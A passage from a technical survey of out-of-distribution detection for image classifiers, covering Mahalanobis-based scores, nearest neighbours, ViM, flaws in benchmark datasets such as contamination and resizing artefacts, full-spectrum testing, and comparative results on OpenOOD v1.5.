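Suppose an ID image has a squared distance of 2 in the directions that separate the classes and 110 in the other directions, while an outlier has 12 and 95. The totals are 112 and 107, so the outlier is wrongly ranked as closer to the training data. If the background distances are 111 and 96, coming almost entirely from the directions that don't separate the classes, subtracting them gives relative scores of 1 and 11, which correctly rank the outlier as farther away.

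In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 74.9% to 81.0%, though MSP reached 80.1% on the same network. The gain was largest for a network that classifies bacteria from fragments of DNA, with unfamiliar bacteria as outliers. There the ordinary distance had an AUROC of 53.1%, close to chance, and the relative distance 69.0%. The ordinary distance had reached 66.2% earlier in training, but it got worse while the classifier's test accuracy improved.

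Subtraction helped less when Ren and colleagues took a network pre-trained on a large general dataset and fine-tuned it on the ID classes. A vision transformer trained this way reached 94.4% on the CIFAR-100 test with the ordinary distance and 93.1% with the relative one. They suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the uninformative directions. The relative distance can also miss inputs that are abnormal only in directions where the class and background Gaussians match, because subtraction cancels the evidence.

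The original weakness persists in networks trained from scratch. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) reports that the ordinary distance averaged 68.8% AUROC over four near-OOD tests with a ResNet-18. Adjusting the covariance matrix dynamically raised the average to 79.8%.

### Nearest neighbours: dropping the Gaussian

The features of a class may not form a single oval cloud. Photographs of dogs, for example, might form several clusters, with the class mean in an empty region between them. An outlier in that region would have a very low Mahalanobis score.

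*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) presents a score that assumes no particular shape for the distribution of features. The method scales each feature vector to length 1, stores the vectors of all training images, and scores a new input by its distance to the k-th nearest stored vector. With k = 50, the paper's choice for CIFAR-10, a single odd training image near an outlier cannot make the outlier look familiar. The method avoids inverting a matrix, which can be numerically unstable, but it must store and search the training features. Approximate search takes milliseconds even in very large collections.

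To support the change, Sun and colleagues tested the features of each class for normality, and every class failed. With thousands of images per class, such a test can fail a class for even a small departure from a Gaussian, so these results alone do not show that the departures harm detection.

The comparison on CIFAR-10 is more informative. With the same ResNet-18, the nearest-neighbour score had an average FPR@95 of 29.2% over five outlier sets, against 37.9% for the Mahalanobis score. Neither score was better on all five sets. The nearest-neighbour score wrongly accepted far fewer photographs of places (47.8% against 83.5%) but three times as many house numbers (28.0% against 9.2%).

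Sun and colleagues found that the raw features of a standard classifier work poorly for this purpose and that scaling them to equal length is essential. Detection improved further when they trained the network with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart. The average FPR@95 of nearest neighbours fell to 11.1%, compared with 16.5% for a Mahalanobis score on the same network. The contrastive network trained for 500 epochs (passes over the training set) instead of 100, so longer training may explain some of the improvement.

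### ViM: using the directions that logits ignore

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet turns 2,048 features into 1,000 logits. At least 1,048 directions in feature space therefore have no effect on the logits, so an input's features can change by any amount along them without changing MSP or energy. *ViM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) shows that these directions help to detect outliers. The paper tests a score based only on the angle between an input's features and the directions that affect the logits. On a large ImageNet network, this score detected textures with an AUROC of 95.5%, better than every logit-based score in the comparison.

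A second score from the same paper, the residual, did better still. It finds the ignored information from the training data instead of from the classifier's weights:

1. Shift the origin of feature space so that the logits need no bias term.
2. Find the D directions in which the training features extend furthest from the new origin. Together these span the principal space.
3. Split a new input's features into a part inside the principal space and a part perpendicular to it. The length of the perpendicular part is the residual.

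*In or Out?* uses the usual settings of D = 1,000 for networks with at least 2,048 features and D = 512 for those with between 768 and 2,048. ID features have small residuals because the principal space contains most of their variation. The residual can therefore be useful even when a network has fewer features than classes, where movement in every direction may change the logits.

The residual does not depend on which class an input resembles. Wang and colleagues think this is why it does worse on photographs of plants, which a detector must distinguish from similar known classes. ViM (virtual-logit matching) combines the residual with the logits. It multiplies the residual r(x) by a constant α, chosen so that the product and the largest logit have the same average over training images. It then appends the product to the list of logits as the logit of an extra "outlier" class, and uses the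 softmax probability of that class as the OOD score.

Ranking inputs by this probability is equivalent to ranking them by

α · r(x) + E(x)

where E(x) is the energy score. Take two inputs with the logits (5, 1, 0) and an energy of −5.02. If their scaled residuals are 3 and 9, the extra class gets a probability of 12% for one and 98% for the other, although neither energy nor MSP can tell them apart.

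On the large ImageNet network, ViM reached an average AUROC of 90.9% over four outlier sets, compared with 86.6% for the best earlier score. Adding the residual can also worsen detection, as it did on a newer network.

### Mahalanobis++: removing feature length

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) investigated why the Mahalanobis score works well on some ImageNet networks and badly on others of similar quality. They took outliers from NINCO, a dataset whose makers had removed images showing ImageNet classes. At the usual threshold, a vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy accepted 31.3% of these outliers, while SwinV2-B, a different transformer with 87.1% accuracy, accepted 58.2%.

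The length of the feature vectors explains the difference between the two models. If the features of a class were Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, nearly all of them would have about the same length, because the independent deviations across dimensions would average out. The first transformer's features came close to this pattern. In SwinV2-B, the lengths varied widely both within and between classes, and long vectors got high OOD scores whether or not the image was an outlier. Outliers with short vectors were therefore mistaken for in-distribution images.

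In a small example, two classes have means at (4, 0) and (0, 4), with a variance of 1 in every direction. A vivid dog photograph has the features (9, 0), in the same direction as the first mean, and a blank image has (0.5, 0.5). Their squared distances to the nearest mean are 25 and 12.5, so the dog is twice as unfamiliar as the blank image by this measure. After scaling to length 1, the dog's features are (1, 0), the same as the scaled mean of its class, while the blank image's are (0.71, 0.71), halfway between the classes.

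Mahalanobis++ divides every feature vector by its length, both when estimating the means and covariance and when scoring new inputs. This lowered the share of NINCO images that SwinV2-B accepted from 58.2% to 31.3%. On the same test, ViM accepted 50.4% and plain energy 38.3%. Müller and Hein also found that artificially lengthening the feature vectors of outliers improved detection, while shortening them worsened it. This experiment is stronger evidence for their explanation than the correlation alone.

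Scaling the features also fixed some odd failures. In 17 simple tests with noise and synthetic images, such as plain colours, SwinV2-B accepted at least 10% of the outliers in ten when using the ordinary score and in none when using scaled features.

Across 44 ImageNet networks and five outlier sets, scaling lowered the mean FPR@95 from 42.5% to 34.9%. ViM averaged 41.9% and nearest neighbours 48.9%, so dropping the Gaussian model, which had helped on CIFAR-10, gave no general advantage here. Scaling did not help three of the networks. Two of these were trained with the same recipe as the transformer that had done well from the start, and their feature lengths already matched those expected under a Gaussian.

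### Several layers again, and compressed features

Mahalanobis++ uses only the last layer. *MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) returns to using earlier layers, without fitting weights on outliers. It scales the features of two layers to length 1, joins them into one vector and computes a single Mahalanobis distance. The two layers are always the last one before the logits and the one where the variation in the features most abruptly becomes concentrated in fewer directions.

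A joint distance can detect combinations of features that look normal in each layer separately. Suppose one feature from each layer has mean 0 and variance 1, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. Adding the squared distances of the two layers gives 4.5 for both (1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5). The joint squared distance is about 2.4 for the first point and 45 for the second, because the second point's features differ by 3 and the two features rarely differ by more than 1 in the training data.

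The longer vector makes the covariance harder to estimate. If the estimated variance in some direction is ten times too small, inverting the covariance matrix makes squared distances in that direction ten times too large. MM++ therefore uses shrinkage, which mixes the estimated matrix with one that has equal variance in every direction. A formula calculates the proportions from the ID data.

On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, MM++ had an average AUROC of 92.2% over five outlier sets, compared with 89.8% for Mahalanobis++. Most of the gain came from textures, where the AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.0%. Another method, which adds up distances across layers and fine-tunes the classifier, reached 94.3%.

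Hossain and colleagues also tested MM++ on a version of ImageNet in which some classes have far fewer training images than others. MM++ raised the average from 80.2% to 83.9%, but four of the six outlier sets contain blurred, redrawn or newly photographed versions of ImageNet classes. The paper calls these sets near-OOD, but this report classes them as covariate shifts, which most researchers don't want a detector to flag. On each of the two sets with unknown classes, MM++ gained less than one point.

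Shrinkage improved detection more than the second layer did in one test that used corrupted ImageNet photographs as outliers. Mahalanobis++ had an AUROC of 74.9%, adding the second layer raised it to 76.1%, and adding shrinkage raised it to 84.4%. However, Hossain and colleagues also report that the finished method improved markedly when it used two layers instead of one, so the second layer may help mainly once the covariance estimate is stable. Adding a third layer made the results worse.

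*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) also joins features from an early and a late layer of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. A small additional network combines the Mahalanobis distance with two other signals into one score. Using both layers instead of only the late one raised the average AUROC over three outlier sets from 92.7% to 93.7%.

The paper's main claim concerns centre loss, a training penalty on the distance between each image's features and the centre of its class. It makes classes more compact, and one might expect outliers to stand out more clearly as a result. Removing it instead raised the average AUROC from 93.7% to 94.8%, while classification accuracy fell slightly, from 93.4% to 93.1%. Ray suggests that over-tight clusters leave less room to separate outliers and distort the covariance estimate. (Why compression might erase information about outliers is a question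 for the section on causes of failure.)

This evidence is weak, partly because Ray trained the version without centre loss only once. Five training runs of the version with it that differed only in random seed ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, so a gain of about one point could be largely chance. The additional network also trained on house numbers and random noise, and the test included different images of both kinds. It did not train on the third outlier set, classes from CIFAR-100, where the AUROC rose from 89.6% to 90.8%. Ray writes that leaving house numbers out of the training made them harder to detect, but the paper's results show a small rise, from 91.6% to 92.2%.

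Compact classes can also help. Contrastive training makes classes more compact, and it improved nearest-neighbour detection in experiments by Sun and colleagues. *MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) bases a score on neural collapse, the tendency of features late in training to gather tightly around class means that are equally far apart. An ID input then lies close to one mean and far from all the others, while an outlier's distances tend to be more even. MahaVar adds the variance of these distances to Mahalanobis++, since high variance suggests that an input is ID.

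Suppose two inputs both have a squared distance of 40 to the nearest of three classes. The first has a squared distance of 100 to each of the other two classes, and the second has 60, so the variances of their squared distances are 800 and 89. Mahalanobis++ gives both inputs the same score, but MahaVar marks the second as more unfamiliar. Kim and Yoon report that the variance term improved on earlier Mahalanobis scores on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They also note that a thousand class means can be equally far apart only in a space of at least 999 dimensions. A standard vision transformer has 768 features, so with a thousand classes the difference in variance between ID inputs and outliers is smaller.

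## Which datasets stand in for the unknown, and what is wrong with them?

No one can collect a representative sample of every input a classifier might receive, so researchers take outliers from datasets whose classes differ from those it was trained on. For ID inputs, they use the test images of the dataset used for training. All the image results in the previous two sections depend on the choice of datasets.

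### How OpenOOD is built

For years each team chose its own out-of-distribution test sets. Zhang and colleagues surveyed the test sets used in more than 100 papers from leading conferences and found no consistent pattern. *OpenOOD*, by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), offered a common benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues revised as OpenOOD v1.5.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD sets | Far-OOD sets |
|---|---|---|
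| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-1K or its 200-class subset | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

Among the datasets used with CIFAR, Tiny ImageNet contains shrunken photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, MNIST contains handwritten digits, SVHN contains house numbers, and Places365 contains scenes. Among those used with ImageNet, SSB-hard has 49,000 images from ImageNet-21K, the much larger collection that includes ImageNet-1K. The iNaturalist set shows plants, while OpenImage-O and NINCO contain varied images checked by hand.

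For CIFAR, the near and far groups are based on content, but for ImageNet they are based on how difficult detection is. The ImageNet groups have also changed between versions, as the 2022 version counted iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near-OOD. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 come from the same parent collection, so they also differ little in style.

Datasets with different class names can still show the same things, so benchmark builders also have to remove overlapping images. For the CIFAR-10 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365. They set aside another 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images, from 20 classes, for tuning detectors.

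### Resizing artefacts

CIFAR images measure only 32 by 32 pixels, so larger photographs used as outliers have to be cropped or scaled down to match. Liang and colleagues made two versions each of Tiny ImageNet and the scene dataset LSUN, one with small crops and the other with whole images scaled down. The scaled-down versions, which other papers call TIN-R and LSUN-R, became some of the most popular outlier sets in the field.

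Tack and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, noticed that the reduced images contained artificial noise from a faulty resizing operation. To find out how much this mattered, they designed a score that needs no neural network:

1. For each image, add up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. A smooth row with the brightness values 100, 102, 103 and 105 gives 4 + 1 + 4 = 9, while a noisy row with 100, 110, 98 and 109 gives 100 + 144 + 121 = 365.
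2. Calculate the average of this sum over the training images.
3. Use the distance between the image's sum and that average as the OOD score.

With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, this score had an AUROC of 95.7% on LSUN-R and 90.5% on the reduced ImageNet images. Tack and colleagues then built replacement sets with a standard resizing function, and the AUROC fell to 44.1% and 52.8%, close to chance. A high AUROC on the original sets therefore does not show that a detector recognises unfamiliar objects.

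Zhang and colleagues excluded both reduced sets from OpenOOD v1.5. The ODIN results for cropped photographs in the section on output scores do not come from these sets. But house numbers remain in the benchmark, and the smoothness score reached 85.9% on them. The MSP baseline, which uses a trained classifier, reached 91.9% in experiments by Liu and colleagues. House numbers are therefore a weak test of whether a detector responds to image content.

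### Known objects among the outliers

The 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K cover so many everyday objects that almost any collection of photographs contains some of them. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein) inspected 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets and counted those that showed an ImageNet-1K object, leaving out unclear cases.

| Outlier set | Images showing an ID object | In OpenOOD v1.5 for ImageNet? |
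|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | No |
| Species | 57.0% | No |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | No |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | Yes, near-OOD |
| Textures | 25.6% | Yes, far-OOD |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | No |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | Yes, far-OOD |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% | Yes, far-OOD |

Some of this contamination comes from overlapping class lists. Places has a class "hayfield", for example, and ImageNet-1K has a class "hay". In other cases the class is new but a known object appears in the picture, such as an aeroplane in a photograph of the sky or a zebra in the "striped" class of Textures.

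Accepting one of these images is correct but counts as an error. They make up 41.6% of SSB-hard. Suppose a perfect detector flags every true outlier and treats the contaminated images like any other ID input. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs, it would also accept 95% of the contaminated images, for an FPR@95 of about 40%. Its AUROC would be 58.4% + ½ · 41.6%, or about 79%, because a contaminated image would outrank an ordinary ID image only half the time. Real detectors can score better than this if they miss a known object in the background, because flagging the image as an outlier then counts as correct.

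Contamination can favour the weaker classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a flying fox, a large bat that is not an ImageNet-1K class, with oranges behind it. A vision transformer recognised the oranges, which are a known class, with enough confidence that the detector accepted the image, and the benchmark counted this as an error. A ResNet-50 mistook the bat for a squirrel monkey, but with so little confidence that the detector flagged the image, and the benchmark counted this as a success.

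Removing the contaminated images lowered a vision transformer's FPR@95 on Species by 25.6 points with MSP and 33.2 points with the Mahalanobis score, and on Places by 19.6 and 26.3 points. Contamination had made both scores look worse than they were and hidden part of the Mahalanobis score's advantage. ReAct's ImageNet tests included Places and Textures, so its reported error rates are probably too high as well.

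Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO, short for "No ImageNet Class Objects". They chose 64 classes and checked dictionary definitions and biological taxonomy to confirm that none fell under an ImageNet-1K class. The northern elephant seal qualified, for example, because it is not a sea lion. They then looked at every image themselves, with a vision transformer's top five predictions on screen to remind them of the 1,000 known classes, and removed any doubtful ones, which left 5,879. They argue that this filtering could not have been automated, because a program able to do it would already have solved the problem the dataset is meant to test.

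The clean set still contains very difficult outliers. The best detector in the study, a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often confused with sea lions, as a person might. It also accepted 84% of doughnuts, which networks often mistook for bagels, though a person probably wouldn't.

Averages over photographs can also hide basic failures, so Bitterwolf and colleagues added 17 sets of simple synthetic images. One ConvNeXt network with the Mahalanobis score accepted every plain black, white and grey image, the kind a blocked or broken camera could produce. MSP on the same network rejected them all.

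NINCO's classes are not a random sample of what a classifier might encounter, and *ICONIC-444* (2026), which introduces a dataset of 3.1 million images, criticises NINCO for being small. New forms of contamination also keep appearing. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the supposedly unknown classes had leaked into the data used to fit the detector. A check for overlap between known and unknown classes misses this error because the leaked classes form separate clusters.

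### Tuning on the test outliers

Many scores have adjustable settings. As described earlier, the settings for ODIN and the multi-layer Mahalanobis method were chosen using images from the same outlier sets used to test them.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, proposed a test with three datasets instead of two. To test MSP, for example, they trained a classifier on the ID dataset, chose the threshold that best separated ID images from a second dataset, and measured accuracy with outliers from a third. Rotating the datasets through these roles gave 308 combinations for each method. They also tested an ordinary classifier trained to separate ID images from the second dataset. This method can look excellent in a two-dataset test because it only has to learn what those particular outliers look like.

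Guessing gives an accuracy of 50% when there are equal numbers of ID images and outliers. Shafaei and colleagues found that the accuracy of existing methods quickly fell towards 50% as the images became larger and more realistic. Their test is stricter than comparing AUROCs because it also penalises a threshold that fails on new outliers.

OpenOOD v1.5 tunes detectors on separate images, from classes that do not appear in the test outliers. This prevents the most direct leak, but the tuning images still come from collections that also supply test images. The CIFAR benchmarks use Tiny ImageNet for both, and the ImageNet benchmarks use OpenImage-O. A detector can therefore still adapt to the style of one of its test sets.

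The choice of tuning set matters even without a direct leak. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, tuned the same detectors on different outlier sets from OpenOOD, and the error rates varied enough that the detectors' ranking could change. Tuning on random noise, as was done for ReAct, did not remove the problem, because the results depended on the noise's strength.

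Mondal and colleagues suggest tuning detectors using the training data alone. They hold back a few of the known classes, train a new network on the rest, and treat the held-back classes as outliers. After repeating this with different classes, they choose the detector settings that work best on average and apply them to the original network. This worked better than tuning on noise or adversarial images for detectors with many settings, but made little difference for those with few. The method requires training several extra networks. The held-back classes also resemble the known ones in style, so they represent near-OOD inputs better than they represent images from a broken camera.

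### New classes in new styles

Outliers from another dataset usually differ from the ID images in style as well as content, so a detector can succeed by reacting to style alone. In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) demonstrated this on a network trained on MNIST digits, using a score built from the mean and standard deviation of each channel in the first layer. These statistics capture an image's style but hardly any of its content. On the near-OOD sets, which contained letters and clothing, the score's average AUROC was 99.8%, compared with 99.5% for energy. On the far-OOD sets it was almost 100%.

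To measure the response to content separately, one needs outliers in the same style as the training data. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, took theirs from ImageNet-21K, whose makers had collected and labelled images in the same way as for ImageNet-1K. They selected the classes in several steps:

1. Remove all ImageNet-1K classes, along with broader and narrower terms for them. "Frozen dessert" goes, for example, because it includes the known class "ice cream".
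2. Remove all living things, because the class hierarchy handles them inconsistently. It does not list cattle under "herbivore", for instance.
3. Remove classes that a coarser reading of the known classes would include. A network that separates dogs from vehicles may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles, so it is unclear whether a cat is an outlier.
4. Inspect the remaining classes by hand and drop those that look like a known class, such as the viola, which people confuse with the violin.

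The dataset has 31,807 images in 637 classes. It is cleaner than most outlier sets, but it contains no unknown animals or plants, which are among the hardest cases in NINCO.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky compared covariate shift, using ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in other styles, with semantic shift, using ImageNet-OOD. They sorted the images in both sets by distance from the nearest ImageNet-1K photograph, measured with a network that had not been trained on ImageNet. At equal distances, energy, ViM and ReAct detected the restyled known objects more easily than the new ones.

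One photograph of an ostrich illustrates the effect. MSP and the three newer scores all ranked it as more familiar than 99% of the images in ImageNet-OOD. The classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence in a zoomed-in version, which MSP ranked as more familiar than 95% of the ImageNet-OOD images. That share fell to 84% for energy and to about 61% for ViM and ReAct.

They also tried the scores on networks with random weights. An untrained network has not learned any distribution, so its scores should not separate one set of images from another, and the AUROC should be about 50%. The AUROC was about 50% for ImageNet-OOD, but heavily blurred ImageNet images scored as outliers and noisy ones as strongly in-distribution. Training may change these responses, but the experiment shows that some of them come from simple image statistics rather than anything the network has learned.

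The main comparison used 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table gives average AUROCs. In the last column, the detector has to accept ImageNet-R and flag ImageNet-OOD.

| Score | ImageNet-1K against OpenImage-O | ImageNet-1K against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% |
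| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% |

Several newer scores beat MSP by three to five points on OpenImage-O, which comes from a different source, but no score in the study gained as much as one point on ImageNet-OOD, whose outliers match the training data in style. The two sets also differ in content, so style may not explain the whole change. The study used the settings from each score's original paper, which may have hurt scores such as ReAct on networks that their designers had not used.

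MSP comes closest to chance in the last column, but every score there is below 50%, so a restyled known object usually looks more unfamiliar than a new object in the usual style.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky found that the maximum logit and MSP ranked the outliers in ImageNet-OOD almost identically. The maximum logit did slightly better because it treated more of the misclassified ImageNet photographs as familiar, which counts as a success if the only aim is to detect new classes. But a safety system would normally need to flag those photographs, and when the aim was to flag any input that the classifier gets wrong, MSP did better, with an AUROC of 86.9% against 84.1%.

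### Full-spectrum testing

Yang, Zhou and Liu introduced full-spectrum testing, which checks whether a detector responds to content and ignores style. It adds covariate-shifted images of known classes to the ID test set, keeps the same outliers, and counts any shifted image the detector flags as a false alarm.

For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues added three sets of images of known classes. ImageNet-C contains photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. ImageNet-R contains images in different styles, and ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected set of ordinary photographs. Adding them lowered the AUROC of MSP on a ResNet-50 from 76.0% to 60.8% for near-OOD and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far-OOD. Most scores lost more than 10 points of AUROC on near-OOD. The network and the outliers were unchanged, so the whole drop came from the detectors scoring the added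 images as unfamiliar.

MOS, which trains the classifier to sort images first into broad groups and then into classes, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. Training on artificially altered images also helped. One such method, AugMix, raised MSP's near-OOD result to 63.1% and raised SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored template for each class, from 61.2% to 69.7%.

The effect can be much larger in small networks. In the MNIST test, Yang, Zhou and Liu added house numbers and digits from postal mail as ID inputs, and the near-OOD AUROC of energy fell from 99.5% to 31.6%. They also trained a network to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one Spanish collection and added chest X-rays from two other sources as ID inputs. With CT scans as outliers, MSP had an AUROC of 11.3%, which means that the CT scan scored higher than the X-ray in almost nine out of ten pairs, as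 if it were the more familiar image. The network was trained on fewer than 5,000 images, which may explain part of this failure.

Their remedy, SEM, resembles the relative Mahalanobis distance. It estimates how rare an image's last-layer features are and subtracts how rare its style is:

S(x) = −log p(features) + log p(style)

where the style is the set of first-layer statistics described above. If style and content vary independently, this leaves only the rarity of the content. SEM raised the average near-OOD AUROC on the chest X-ray test to 97.2%. But when the outliers were CIFAR-10 photographs, which look nothing like X-rays, it managed only 52.5%. Subtracting the style can remove the most obvious sign that an input does not belong.

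The outliers in these tests still differ in style from the ID images, which may help or hurt a detector in ways that are hard to separate from the effect of content. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) therefore proposes ImageNet-FS-X, in which ID images and outliers have the same styles.

### Should a detector flag covariate shift?

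Full-spectrum testing assumes that a detector should accept altered images of known classes, such as the blurred dog described earlier. Zhang and colleagues point out that a system usually withholds its prediction for a flagged input, so flagging these images may discard correct predictions.

Their own results weaken this argument. The ResNet-50 classified 76.2% of the original ImageNet test images correctly, but only 54.4% of the larger ID set that includes the altered images. A detector that accepted every image in the larger set, as the benchmark requires, would let through wrong labels for almost half of them. Some of the flags counted as false alarms would have prevented an error.

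*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025), a set of medical benchmarks, instead argues for measuring detection and generalisation separately, though it accepts that full-spectrum testing has value. Privacy rules often make medical training data scarce, so a classifier may never learn to handle images from a new scanner. The paper argues that detecting the change can then be more useful than trying to make the classifier handle it. OpenMIBOOD therefore tests whether a detector can tell covariate-shifted images from in-distribution ones.

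Gutbrod and colleagues also show that the line between the two kinds of shift is hard to draw in medicine. A classifier trained to recognise Alzheimer's disease from MRI scans might receive a CT scan of the same patient. Alzheimer's is still one of its classes, so by the usual definition this is only a covariate shift. But a CT scan shows the loss of brain tissue less clearly, and they count it as near-OOD because they expect the classifier to be unreliable on it.

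This is a better criterion than the label alone, because it ties the flag to the risk of a wrong answer. It also means that whether an image should be flagged depends on the classifier. In a video of an operation, smoke may not matter to a program that identifies surgical instruments if there are no instruments in that part of the picture, but the same smoke could hide the organs that another program has to recognise.

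The benchmarks cannot capture this distinction because each fixes the correct response in advance. The test by Yang, Zhou and Liu counts it as an error when a detector flags a chest X-ray because it comes from another hospital, while OpenMIBOOD counts it as a success when a detector flags a brain scan because it comes from another MRI scanner.

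## Which score does best on the standard benchmarks?

No score does best on every benchmark. The ranking changes with the dataset, the type of network and how it was trained. Zhang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, testing 40 methods for OpenOOD v1.5 in October 2024. Later papers mostly use the same datasets but differ in how they tune the scores, which networks they test and how they count errors.

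### Results from OpenOOD v1.5

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times and averaged the results. For ImageNet-1K, they used a single ResNet-50 that was already public. The table gives average AUROCs. MDSEns is the version of the Mahalanobis score that combines several layers.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet-1K, near-OOD | ImageNet-1K, far-OOD |
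|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| MDSEns | 60.4% | 73.9% | 49.7% | 67.5% |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ViM | 88.7% | 93.5% | 72.1% | 92.7% |
| ReAct | 87.1% | 90.4% | 77.4% | 93.7% |
| ASH | 75.3% | 78.5% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH had the highest AUROC on both ImageNet-1K groups, but on CIFAR-10's near-OOD sets it was almost 13 points below MSP. Nearest neighbours scored 2.6 points above MSP on CIFAR-10 but 4.9 points below it on ImageNet-1K. The CIFAR-10 differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since the standard deviation over the three training runs was 0.2 points for nearest neighbours and 1.0 for ASH.

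The ranking of scores can change even when the outliers stay the same. On the 200-class subset of ImageNet, with a ResNet-18 as the classifier, MSP reached 83.3% on near-OOD and ASH reached 82.4%. The only post-hoc score that beat MSP was a minor variant that divides the logits by a fitted temperature (83.7%).

Progress has been much greater on far-OOD than on near-OOD. On ImageNet-1K, MSP ranked 14.8% of the far-OOD pairs wrongly and ASH 4.3%, a reduction of about 70%. On near-OOD the share fell only from 24.0% to 21.8%. Energy, ViM and nearest neighbours all beat MSP on far-OOD but did worse than it on near-OOD. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers have mainly designed and tested their scores on far-OOD sets.

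Contaminated test images also lower the near-OOD figures. SSB-hard makes up half of the ImageNet-1K near-OOD average, and even a perfect detector would reach only about 79% on it, as calculated earlier. A perfect detector's near-OOD average would therefore be about 90%, still more than 11 points above ASH's.

MDSEns did no better than guessing on near-OOD for ImageNet-1K, despite its success in 2018. OpenOOD's ban on tuning with the test outliers is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because tuning on adversarial images had usually worked almost as well. The relative Mahalanobis distance did far better, reaching 77.0% on the same test. Subtracting the background distance improved on the ordinary Mahalanobis distance by more than 21 points on the same network.

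Zhang and colleagues also tested methods that change the classifier's training without using outliers. RotPred adds a second task, predicting how far an image has been rotated, and LogitNorm trains the network with logit vectors scaled to a fixed length. On CIFAR-10, both exceeded 92% on near-OOD and 96% on far-OOD, better than any post-hoc score. On ImageNet-1K, neither matched ASH. RotPred scored 76.5% on near-OOD and 90.0% on far-OOD, and LogitNorm scored 74.6% and 91.5%. Zhang and colleagues think such methods may need larger networks or longer training on a dataset that large. Some also reduce the classifier's accuracy. The contrastive training method CSI lowered it from 77.3% to 61.6% on CIFAR-100.

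### The network and its training

Zhang and colleagues repeated the ImageNet-1K test with two vision transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The transformers showed no clear advantage in detecting outliers, although they classify more accurately than the ResNet-50 (81.1% and 81.6% against 76.2%) and more accurate classifiers often detect outliers better. ASH and ReAct, the two best scores on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while the relative Mahalanobis distance did much better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that most post-hoc scores suit only the convolutional networks on which their designers developed them.

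SCALE and ASH-S fail on Swin-B as well as on Swin-T, the smaller vision transformer described earlier. Kim and Yoon measured an AUROC of 63.6% for SCALE and 23.2% for ASH-S on Swin-B, although these two methods performed best in their main comparison on a ResNet-50.

Training on images altered with AugMix, which helped in full-spectrum testing, also improves the standard results, although AugMix was not designed for OOD detection. On ImageNet-1K it raised near-OOD AUROC by 1.5 points for MSP (from 76.0% to 77.5%), 2.5 points for ReAct (from 77.4% to 79.9%) and 4.0 points for ASH (from 78.2% to 82.2%). The ASH result was the highest near-OOD AUROC in the comparison.

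The benefit of augmentation depends on the method and the dataset. On the 200-class subset, AugMix added only 0.5 points to ASH. RegMixup, which trains on blends of images, raised MSP there from 83.3% to 84.1% but lowered ASH from 82.4% to 79.4%. On ImageNet-1K, PixMix slightly improved ASH on near-OOD but reduced its far-OOD AUROC from 95.7% to 92.2%. Zhang and colleagues propose that varied training images make a network rely less on superficial patterns, which outliers may share with known classes. They did not test this idea, and it does not explain why augmentation sometimes made detection worse.

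Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, varied the training objective instead. They trained ResNet-18s on three OpenOOD datasets, five times per objective. Cross-entropy, the standard loss, raises the probability of the correct class. The three alternatives were:

- Prototype loss, which pulls an image's features towards a learned centre for its class.
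- Triplet loss, which makes an image's features closer to those of another image from its class than to those of an image from a different class.
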